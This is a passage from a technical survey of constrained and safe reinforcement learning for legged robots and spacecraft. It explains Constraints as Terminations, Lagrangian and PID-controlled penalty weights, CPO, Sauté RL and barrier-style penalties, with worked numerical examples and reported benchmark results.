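*Safe Value Functions* therefore recommends the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though its theorem allows any larger one. The designer usually doesn't know what that penalty is, so some methods adjust the penalty during training. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that other researchers have used curriculum learning to deal with the instability that large penalties cause. In curriculum learning, training starts with an easier version of the problem and gradually becomes harder.

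A larger penalty doesn't fix every safety problem. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. A collision penalty applies only on contact, so the arm learned to pass very close to the pillars and often collided when they were wider than in training. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten seeds. A penalty for being near a pillar increased the smallest clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 millimetres but made the path about 19% longer.

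Collisions did not end the episode in the main experiments. In preliminary runs where they did, the arm trained without the distance penalty ended up colliding every time. This was probably because the arm lost reward on every step until it reached the goal, and the penalty for colliding was smaller than the losses it avoided by ending the episode early.

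## Can termination be graded by how serious the violation is?

A designer can grade termination by making a violation remove only part of the agent's future reward, with larger violations removing more. This suits limits that a robot can exceed slightly without harm. Ordinary termination removes all future reward whether a motor exceeds its torque limit by 1% or the robot falls on its back.

*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a graded form of termination called Constraints as Terminations and used it to train Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with 12 joints. Training included more than 60 constraints, among them limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, the force of each footfall and the tilt of the body.

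### From a violation to a probability

For each constraint $i$, the designer writes a function $c_i(s,a)$ that is positive when the robot breaks the limit. For torque, $c_i$ is the torque minus the limit. CaT keeps only the positive part, $c_i^+ = \max(0, c_i)$, which is the size of the violation. Solo-12 has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, so a joint that applies 3.5 violates it by 0.5.

CaT then compares the violation with a running maximum, $c_i^{\max}$. After each batch of experience, it moves this number towards the largest violation in the batch:

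$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau) \max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the number changes. The termination probability for the step is

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\, \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that constraint $i$ can cause. If the running maximum for torque is 1 newton-metre, a violation of 0.5 newton-metres gives a ratio of 0.5. If $p_i^{\max} = 0.25$ and no other constraint gives a higher termination probability, $\delta$ is 0.125.

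Dividing by the running maximum puts torques, forces and angles on the same scale, so the designer doesn't have to choose a weight for each. It also makes the same violation produce a larger $\delta$ as the robot improves and the maximum falls. Suppose that early in training the largest torque violation is 4 newton-metres and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.05. A violation of 0.5 then gives $\delta = 0.006$. If the largest violation later falls to 0.5 and $p_i^{\max}$ has risen to 0.25, the same violation gives $\delta = 0.25$, about 40 times as much.

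However, each update to the running maximum depends only on the worst step in the batch. In the Solo-12 training, that was one step out of 98,304 (24 from each of 4,096 simulated robots). Chane-Sane and colleagues found that training was slightly less stable when they used the batch maximum without the moving average.

Since $\delta$ is a maximum over the constraints, breaking ten limits at once is punished no more than breaking only the worst of them. The designer can therefore add constraints without making the total punishment grow, but when one constraint is seriously violated, smaller violations of the others have no effect on $\delta$.

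### What the learner receives

The rest of the method is a small change to PPO. The algorithm collects experience as usual and calculates $\delta$ for every step. It multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$, then passes $\delta$ to the learner in place of the "done" flag. This flag is normally 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 otherwise, and the learner multiplies its estimate of future value by one minus the flag. With both changes, the target for the value estimate becomes

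$$(1-\delta)\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is the usual target. With $\delta = 1$ it is 0, which is slightly harsher than ordinary termination, where the agent keeps the reward for its last step. (One sentence in the paper has the rewards multiplied by $\delta$. This must be a slip, because the algorithm itself multiplies them by $1-\delta$.)

This is a form of stochastic termination, but the algorithm uses the termination probability directly instead of drawing a random number to decide whether to terminate. This gives the same average result with less noise.

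A violation also does not reset the simulator, so the robot continues from its current state and can learn from what follows. If it is leaning too far and starts to straighten up, its violation shrinks, $\delta$ falls and its reward rises, so it can learn to recover. A reset would cut off this experience and keep the robot near its starting position, a problem that Sun and colleagues called limited state visitation.

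*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) later used the same formula for legged robots that also handle objects.

### What a violation costs the agent

For a robot that earns 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$, a future without violations is worth 100. If it violates a constraint on every step with the same $\delta$, its value satisfies $V = (1-\delta)(1 + \gamma V)$, so

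$$V = \frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.125$, this is $0.875/0.13375 \approx 6.5$. The table gives other cases for $p_i^{\max} = 0.25$. The last column shows how much extra reward the robot would have to gain on a single step to make one violation worthwhile.

| Violation as a share of the running maximum | $\delta$ | Value after one violation | Value if it happens on every step | Extra reward that makes one violation pay |
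|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 4% | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 87.5 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 75 | 2.9 | 33.3 |

A small violation lowers the robot's value only slightly if it happens once, but much more if it happens repeatedly. For example, a violation at 4% of the running maximum halves that value if it happens on every step.

As with ordinary termination, how much the agent loses by a violation depends on how much future reward it expects, so the designer doesn't have to set a termination penalty in units of reward. If the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the agent loses ten times as much by a violation.

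### Why hard termination learned nothing

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods in simulation on flat ground, where the robot had to follow velocity commands without seeing the terrain. They trained each method with four seeds and measured the total reward and the share of time that at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
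| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with $p_i^{\max} = 1$ for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593 ± 50 | 8% ± 1% |
| CaT | 683 ± 6 | 0.5% ± 0.3% |

The method in the top row resembles the early-terminated MDP of Sun and colleagues, with $\delta = 1$ whenever the robot breaks any limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that it failed because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. This is plausible with 60 constraints. If an untrained robot broke each one independently on only 5% of steps, it would break at least one on 95% of steps. Its reward would then be 0 on almost every step, whatever it did, and would not distinguish better actions from worse ones. The result is not evidence against Sun and colleagues' full method, which also used a recurrent network and a negative termination reward.

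This baseline did not reset the simulator at a violation either, so the lack of resets cannot explain CaT's success.

The second row is more informative because the robot learned nothing with $p_i^{\max} = 1$, even though $\delta$ still grows with the size of the violation. Grading alone was therefore not enough, and the low cap on $\delta$ must have mattered too. A robot that loses at most 5% of its future reward per step can still learn to walk while it is breaking several limits.

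In the version that worked, Chane-Sane and colleagues divided the constraints into two groups. Hard constraints, which the robot should never break, covered knee and body collisions and the force of each footfall, and had $p_i^{\max} = 1$ throughout training. The rest were soft constraints, with a $p_i^{\max}$ that rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore freely at first and the constraints were enforced more strictly once it could walk.

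N-P3O is the team's own reproduction of a method that adds penalty terms to PPO's training objective. It had trouble learning with the full set of constraints, so the team turned the rules about foot timing and foot contacts into rewards for this method. The two methods thus solved slightly different problems, and the reproduction may perform worse than the method can. Still, the difference in torque violations is 16-fold and the spread between seeds is small.

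### Results on a real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues next trained policies for 10 hours in simulation with a map of the terrain heights around the robot, then ran them on a real Solo-12 without further training. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot so that software could look up the terrain around it. The course had a slope, a platform about as high as the robot's body, and stairs, which the robot climbed forwards and sideways. Four policies each attempted every obstacle ten times.

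| Version | Success, all obstacles | Success, sideways stairs | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints on all terrain | 34.4% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

The real robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, which matches the flat-ground simulation, although the obstacles were much harder. This is good evidence that the constraint carries over from simulation to this robot.

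Turning the task itself into a constraint made the robot more successful but also more likely to exceed the torque limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that this robot tried unsafe behaviour more readily in order to keep up its speed. The maximum in the formula may have contributed, because if moving too slowly already gives $\delta = 0.2$, a torque violation that would give 0.15 does not increase $\delta$.

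In the last row, a constraint conflicts with the task. The style constraints kept the robot's body level and its hips close to their normal angle, and the main versions applied them only on flat ground. When the robot had to obey them everywhere, it succeeded in only 17.5% of its attempts at the platform, which it cannot climb without tilting its body.

*Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations* (Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro, 2026) applied CaT to a simulated H1, a human-sized two-legged robot, and kept most of the original settings. The policies learned to walk on rough ground and, separately, to carry a box from one pillar to another. Two of the constraints, on how high the feet lift and how far they tilt, were inactive for the first 20% of training. When they took effect, the reward dropped because the robot was already violating them, and most versions recovered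 only gradually.

The best version gave the value estimate extra information from the simulator, such as contact forces and foot height. This makes sense because the estimate has to predict future values of $\delta$, which depend on these quantities. The policy did not need the extra information, so a real robot could run it without those measurements.

### Penalties become cheaper during a violation

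CaT multiplies the whole reward, including any penalties, by $1-\delta$. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain how this can work against the constraints. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to move its gripper to a given position and angle under lunar gravity.

Suppose the reward is $r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, $\psi$ is the power the robot uses and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. After scaling, the agent receives

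$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

At $\delta = 0.25$, the penalty for power falls to three quarters of its full value, and at $\delta = 1$ it falls to zero. This is a problem because the penalty shrinks when the robot breaks a torque or speed limit, and the robot is likely to be using a lot of power then, since power is torque multiplied by speed.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe this as a reward for violating the constraint, but a violation benefits the agent only when $r + \gamma V(s')$ is negative. The new target is $(1-\delta)(r + \gamma V(s'))$, so a violation brings a negative total closer to zero. It lowers a positive total, even if $r$ contains penalties.

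For example, a robot that can't yet do its task might receive a reward of 0.5 per step and a penalty of 0.8 for power use. Its net reward is −0.3 per step, for a total value of −30. If it also violates a soft constraint as badly as possible on every step, so that $\delta = 0.25$, the total value rises to about −0.9. Ordinary termination gives a robot the same incentive to crash on purpose, but here the robot only has to exceed a limit and keep going.

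They fix this by making every reward term non-negative, so that a violation can only reduce the return. Instead of subtracting $\lambda\psi$, they add a reward proportional to $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is a typical level of power. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power grows. They do the same for jerky movements and for stability.

Chane-Sane and colleagues already assumed non-negative rewards in the original method. They noted that this loses no generality if the reward has a lower bound, presumably because the designer can add a constant. But a constant added to every reward is an alive bonus, and it changes behaviour when termination can cut off future reward. Adding 1 per step raises the value of future reward by 100, so a single violation with $\delta = 0.125$ lowers the expected return by an extra 12.5.

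The exponential reward also contains such a bonus, because $e^{-\psi/\mu}$ equals 1 minus a penalty that runs from 0 to 1. In the lunar task, the terms for power, smoothness and stability add up to at most 1.55 per second, compared with 5 for reaching the target. Standing still therefore earns much less than doing the task, but adding many more terms of this kind could produce a robot that does very little.

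The remedy also solves only part of the original problem. During a violation, the robot still gains just three quarters of the usual reward for saving power when $\delta = 0.25$, and none of it when $\delta = 1$.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues derived the problem from the formula and did not train a version with penalties for comparison, so how much it matters in practice is unclear. Leziart and colleagues kept a torque penalty alongside CaT, and all their versions learned to walk. They weighted the penalty to be about a tenth the size of the reward for tracking the velocity command, which probably kept the total reward positive on most steps.

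### What the lunar constraints changed

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained three policies with some constraints missing. One had no soft constraints, one had no limit on body speed, and one had no limit on how far the leg joints could move from their normal angles. They ran each policy on 5,000 simulated robots for 10 seconds on easy terrain. Each cell gives the percentage of time over the limit.

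| Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints | No body speed limit | No joint angle limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Joint speed | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Body speed | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint angle | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Foot stumbling | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

Removing one constraint mostly affected the quantity it had limited. When the joint angle limit was removed, the robot spent eight times as long beyond that angle, while the other measurements barely changed. A designer can therefore tighten or drop one limit without adjusting the rest, which is hard to do with a weighted sum of penalties.

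Some constraints worked much better than others. Knee torque violations almost disappeared, but the constraint on body speed only cut the time over its limit from about 22% to 12%. The task explains much of this difference. The speed limit was 0.25 metres per second and an episode lasted 10 seconds, so a robot that obeyed the limit could travel at most 2.5 metres, and targets could be that far ahead. The robot also received its main reward for being at the target, so arriving sooner increased its total reward.

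Slipping fell only from 4.27% to 2.52%, and no similar conflict with the task explains the remaining slips. Slips may be harder to avoid on uneven ground, or they may have been small compared with the worst slip in each batch, which would have kept $\delta$ low.

These percentages measure how often the robot exceeded a limit, not by how much. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues report that removing the soft constraints left the robot's accuracy "broadly intact", but they give no accuracy figures for the robots with missing constraints. The table therefore shows that the constraints changed behaviour, but not how much they reduced task performance, if at all.

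### One running maximum for several phases

A running maximum can make a constraint too weak if the task has several phases. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a simulated spacecraft that catches tumbling debris. The spacecraft flies up to half a metre towards the object, presses on opposite sides of it with two arms and stops it from turning. Only friction holds the object, so the spacecraft has to keep its body almost still while it presses.

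Suppose the designer limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.01 metres per second throughout. During the approach it travels at about 0.1, a violation of 0.09, and this sets the running maximum. If it later drifts at 0.02 while holding the object, the violation is 0.01, and with $p^{\max} = 0.25$,

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \frac{0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.03$$

The drift may be enough to lose the object, but it reduces the agent's future reward by only 3%. Each batch includes spacecraft that are still approaching, so the running maximum stays high as long as these spacecraft break the limit.

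The remedy is to use two constraints. A loose one limits speed to 0.08 metres per second at all times, and a tight one limits it to 0.01 only while the arms are touching the object. The tight constraint has its own running maximum. The violation of 0.01 is now close to that maximum, so the ratio is close to 1. With $p^{\max} = 0.5$, $\delta$ rises to about 0.5. Of this 18-fold increase, a factor of 9 comes from the separate running maximum and a factor of 2 from the higher $p^{\max}$.

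The tight constraint has to be exactly zero before contact. If the designer phased it in smoothly as the spacecraft came closer, the constraint's running maximum would include part of the large approach speed.

For a similar reason, the limits on the object's own motion apply only after contact. The object tumbles during the approach whatever the agent does. If these limits applied from the start, they would reduce the reward on every step and hide smaller violations that the agent could have avoided.

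To test the remedy, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a version with a single constraint whose limit switched from loose to tight at contact. They ran each policy in 1,000 trials. The table's other feature, which they call gating, makes each phase's rewards depend on the distance to the object and keeps the arms still until the spacecraft is close.

| | Separate loose and tight constraints | One constraint with a switching limit |
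|---|---|---|
| With gating | 99.5% success | 23.8% success |
| Without gating | 54.6% success | 36.9% success |

With gating, the spacecraft with a single constraint reached and gripped the object in every trial and kept hold of it in 96.5% of them. It failed because it could not bring the object fully to rest. Even in successful trials, the spacecraft was still drifting at 0.0137 metres per second at the end, compared with 0.0028 for the version with two constraints. A weak speed constraint during capture would produce this kind of failure.

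However, the gap is larger than the arithmetic suggests. With a switching limit, an approach at 0.1 metres per second exceeds the loose limit by only 0.02, so a drift of 0.01 over the tight limit would give a ratio of 0.5, much higher than the 0.11 in the worked example. Part of the gap may come from a different $p^{\max}$, which the paper does not give for the single constraint. Chance may also have contributed, since the results appear to come from one trained policy per version. The two results in the last column also suggest this, because gating made the single-constraint version worse but greatly helped the other version. The problem with the running maximum follows from the formula, but establishing how much harm it does will take more than one training run.

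### What the method guarantees

Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a limit on the probability of a violation, $P(c_i > 0) \le \epsilon_i$, but $\epsilon_i$ does not appear in the formula for $\delta$ or anywhere else in the algorithm. A designer therefore can't set a limit of, say, violations on at most 1% of steps, and has to choose $p_i^{\max}$, train the robot and see what rate results. The method also has no violation budget, and no Lagrange multiplier that rises until the robot meets such a budget.

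Soft constraints allow some violations by design. In the earlier table, a violation at 4% of the running maximum is worthwhile if it gains the robot more than about 1 unit of reward, the amount it normally earns in one step, so the best policy will accept small violations that are useful enough. In the lunar paper, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore call soft constraints strong preferences and treat the 11.58% figure for body speed as an expected result of the method.

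Violating a hard constraint does not always remove all later reward, although such constraints are described as absolute. With $p_i^{\max} = 1$, $\delta$ equals 1 only if the violation is at least as large as the running maximum. The lunar robot had a hard limit of 150 newtons on the force of a footfall. If the running maximum is 100 newtons over the limit, a footfall of 160 newtons gives $\delta = 0.1$. The constraint becomes stricter once violations are rare, because the running maximum then shrinks towards zero. A designer who wants every violation to count fully from the start can use a violation function that is either 0 or 1.

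Even $\delta = 1$ only removes future reward, so a robot may still do best by collecting a lot of reward quickly and then breaking the limit. In an early-terminated MDP, the designer can prevent this by lowering the termination reward, but CaT has no termination reward.

The hard constraints held well in practice. The lunar robot violated none of them in 5,000 test episodes on easy terrain, all of which ran to full length, though the true violation rate could still be as high as about one episode in 1,700. The debris-catching spacecraft never hit the object with its body in 1,000 trials, but it exceeded the contact force limit on 0.27% of steps.

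Policies can violate soft constraints much more often outside the training conditions. When Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues made the debris tumble up to 2.6 times as fast as in training, success fell from 99.5% to 79.8%. The share of time over the tight speed limit rose from 1.4% to 28.7%, and the share over the matching limit on the spacecraft's rotation rose from 3.0% to 37.7%, though there were still no collisions. The lunar and debris papers tested only in simulation, and both propose combining the learned policy with a formally certified safety method, because CaT alone provides no worst-case guarantee.

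## When is an explicit cost constraint the better choice?

An explicit constraint suits a designer who knows how much cost is acceptable but not how much reward each unit of cost is worth. The designer sets a budget, and the algorithm computes the penalty. In some problems, no fixed penalty leads to the best policy within the budget.

### What a fixed penalty cannot do

Suppose policy A returns 10 at no cost, policy B returns 20 at a cost of 50, and the budget is an average cost of 25 per episode. If the agent picks A or B with equal probability at the start of each episode, it averages a return of 15 at a cost of 25. No other mixture of the two gives a higher average return within the budget.

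With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost, A is worth 10 and B is worth $20 - 50\lambda$. At a penalty of 0.1, B is worth 15, so the agent always chooses B, whose cost is twice the budget. At 0.3, B is worth 5, so the agent always chooses A and gives up 5 of the return it could have had within the budget. At 0.2, A, B and every mixture of them are worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer the equal mixture.

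A fixed penalty per unit of cost can work if there is a good policy between A and B. If policy C returns 16 at a cost of 25, any penalty between 0.16 and 0.24 makes C optimal. A robot that can walk at any speed probably has many such policies, and the designer's difficulty is then to find the right penalty. But if C returns only 14, no penalty makes it optimal, and mixing A and B is still better.

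### A learned price

The Lagrangian method also subtracts $\lambda c_t$ from the reward, but it adjusts $\lambda$ during training. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the method looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the total without limit. If a policy stays within the budget, the total is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. The maximum is therefore the best return within the budget.

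In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, then measures the average cost and updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + K\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose $K$ is 0.0024 and the agent always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. It starts with B, whose cost is 25 over the budget, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.06 per update. After four updates, $\lambda$ reaches 0.24 and the agent switches to A. A's cost is 25 under the budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.18 and the agent switches back to B, then keeps alternating between the two.

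The average over these later updates is the ideal 15 at a cost of 25, but the final policy is either A or B, depending on when training stops. To get the mixture, the designer has to save both policies and choose between them at random in each episode.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) is an early deep learning version of this method. It learns a single value estimate for the combined reward and changes $\lambda$ much more slowly than the policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) notes that RCPO converges to a locally optimal policy within the limit under extra assumptions, such as that every local optimum satisfies the constraint. However, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that changing $\lambda$ slowly can leave the agent over its limit for many updates.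 That paper also uses separate value estimates for reward and cost, because a combined estimate is out of date whenever $\lambda$ changes.

### Why the price overshoots, and how PID control helps

The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late. It keeps rising as long as the cost is over the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls until it is too low, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues saw this oscillation in most Safety Gym environments.

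Engineers call a controller that responds only to an accumulated error an integral controller. Stooke and colleagues add two more terms, which turn it into a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. If $\Delta_k$ is the measured cost minus the limit at update $k$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_{c,k} - J_{c,k-1})\Big), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$$

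The proportional term responds to the current violation. Here are four updates with a limit of 25, $K_I = 0.01$ and no derivative term:

| Measured cost | $\lambda$ with the integral term only | $\lambda$ with $K_P = 0.02$ added |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the proportional term, the penalty is high when the violation is large and drops to zero once the cost is well below the limit. With the integral term alone, the penalty is still 0.2 at that point, which pushes the cost down further.

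The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 with no earlier violations, setting $K_D = 0.05$ gives a penalty weight of 0.4, even though the agent is still within the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO on several Safety Gym tasks. They set a cost limit of 50 in DoggoGoal2, where a four-legged robot has to reach goals among hazards. Raising $K_I$ alone eventually removed the oscillations but reduced the return. In a related task, they traced a similar drop in return to a multiplier that jumped between extremes. Adding a proportional term made $K_I$ much easier to choose, because most of the oscillations disappeared for $K_I$ above 0.0001 and returns stayed relatively high for $K_I$ below 0.1.

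Multiplying all rewards by ten requires a Lagrange multiplier ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's effect on each policy update to match the reward's. With this correction, training in PointGoal1 was almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

PID control mainly improves the training process. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) compared it with an ordinary multiplier and found that PID control made training more stable but gave similar final performance.

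### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates each update without carrying over a penalty weight from the previous one. It considers only policies close to the current one, because its predictions of return and cost are unreliable further away. Among the nearby policies with predicted cost within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward.

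Recovery steps can permanently lower the return when the cost limit is zero. Wagner and colleagues give an example that resembles a robot deciding whether to enter a room. Inside, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other may hit a hazard. Suppose the robot initially enters 20% of the time and sometimes chooses the wrong action inside. The best policy is to enter and choose correctly, but they show that CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, CPO's return is at most 0.2, compared with 0.99 for the best policy.

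CPO's limit on policy change never lets a probability fall to exactly zero. If the cost limit is zero, the cost therefore stays slightly above it, and every update is a recovery step. A small positive cost limit would let CPO leave recovery.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Sootla and colleagues aim to keep every episode within the budget, not only the average. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and replaces the reward once the agent has overspent. Written in terms of reward, and without discounting the cost,

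$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large number. The result is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it. Sootla and colleagues prove that its optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty as $n$ grows. If that problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, the policy is the best one that stays within the budget with probability 1.

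An agent that sees its remaining budget can also combine policies within an episode. Suppose policies A and B spread their reward and cost evenly over 100 steps. The agent can follow B for 50 steps, until it has used its budget of 25, and then follow A. It earns $10 + 5 = 15$, the same as the random mixture, but stays within the budget in every episode. If it had to follow one policy for the whole episode, it could stay within the budget only by choosing A.

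Sootla and colleagues used five seeds and usually 100 test episodes per policy. In a pendulum task, PPO, TRPO and SAC combined with Sauté stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the three algorithms sometimes exceeded it. On a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. In Safety Gym's point-robot task, Sauté still exceeded the budget in a few episodes, and its average return was lower than Lagrangian TRPO's or CPO's.

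Without the remaining budget in its state, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The single-pendulum agent did almost as well without this information, probably because its episodes all started near the same position and used up the budget at similar rates.

One policy can also work for several budgets. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 led to fewer violations than training only with a budget of 60.

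The designer still has to choose $n$. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more such episodes. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1. They also say the method does not address violations during training.

### Sauté compared with termination at the budget

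Sauté closely resembles the early-terminated MDP of Sun and colleagues, which also tracks the total cost. Once the total exceeds the budget, a Sauté agent receives $-n$ on every step whatever it does. If the task never ends, the discounted sum of these rewards is $-n/(1-\gamma)$, or −20,000 with $n = 200$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Termination with a single reward of −20,000 would lead to the same optimal policy.

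In episodes of fixed length, a Sauté agent's total penalty for exceeding its safety budget depends on how many steps remain. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 100,000 with 500 steps left but only 2,000 with ten left. A termination reward does not shrink as the episode goes on, although the future reward that the agent loses when the episode ends early does.

Continuing the episode also uses simulation time on steps where every action earns the same reward, but it makes it possible to measure how far a policy goes over its budget, which the early-terminated runs in OmniSafe's benchmark could not show. Sootla and colleagues' main experiments don't include termination at the budget, so they can't show which approach learns better.

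### A penalty for tasks that never end

A continuing task has no episode in which to spend a fixed budget. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, limit the average cost per step instead. Their extra state $z$ is the accumulated violation, which rises when a step costs more than the limit and falls when it costs less. The new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

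The potential $\Phi$ is zero when the accumulated violation $z$ is negative, grows quadratically up to a threshold $W$, and then grows linearly with slope $\Lambda$. For example, with $W = 100$ and $\Lambda = 4$, one more unit of violation raises $\Phi$ by almost nothing at $z = 0$, by about 2 at $z = 50$, and by 4 at any $z$ above 100. The slope of $\Phi$ acts like a multiplier that grows with $z$ up to a maximum of $\Lambda$.

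As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel. Since $z$ starts at zero, the total over $T$ steps is the task reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$. In ordinary shaping this leftover term is an error, but here it penalizes the violation that remains at the end. An agent that breaks the limit early can therefore make up for it later, which is impossible under Sauté because costs are never negative and the budget never recovers.

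The bounded slope also keeps the reward for each step bounded, whereas the ideal version of Sauté has an infinite penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that lost reward and total violation both grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ with high probability. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm in this setting was $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, before constants. Yu and colleagues argue that a changing multiplier makes such a bound harder to prove because the reward the agent learns from keeps changing. Including $z$ in the state keeps the reward function fixed.

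The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. The designer must know the reward and cost functions, and how far below the limit some policy can keep the average cost. In a small test with 32,000 steps and 10 runs, the algorithm had lower regret and fewer violations than a recent multiplier-based method. It has not yet been shown to work on problems as large as controlling a robot.

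### Penalties that start before the limit

An ordinary multiplier starts at zero and rises only after a violation. At the IJCAI conference in 2025, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed IP3O, a version of PPO whose penalty starts earlier. If $x$ is the predicted average cost minus the limit, the penalty is $\eta$ times

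$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The penalty for each additional unit of cost is $\eta$ above the limit and $\eta e^{x/\alpha}$ below it, where $x$ is the cost minus the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a limit of 25, this penalty shrinks to 37% of $\eta$ at a cost of 24.5 and 2% at a cost of 23.

Because this penalty depends on the policy's average cost, a mixture of A and B can be optimal under fixed settings. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the best mixture has a cost of about 24.2 and a return of 14.8, close to the ideal 25 and 15. Hazra and colleagues state that any $\eta$ at least as large as the correct multiplier, here 0.2, gives the solution to the original problem. In this example, that is only approximately true, because the penalty also discourages using the last part of the budget.

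With a limit of 25, IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two of three groups of tasks and came close to the best in the third. However, Hazra and colleagues used a different $\alpha$ for each group (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0). Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 on two speed-limit tasks increased reward but caused frequent violations, so the agent's safety depended on $\alpha$ as well as the limit.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic barrier. The penalty per unit of cost is $1/(\tau \times \text{slack})$, capped at $\tau$, where the slack is the unused budget. With $\tau = 10$, the penalty is 0.02 with 5 units of slack and 0.2 with half a unit. In the A and B example, the agent would settle at a cost of 24.5 and a return of 14.9. The 0.1 loss in return equals $1/\tau$, which is the bound that Yang and colleagues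 prove for one constraint, apart from a term for an exploration bonus.

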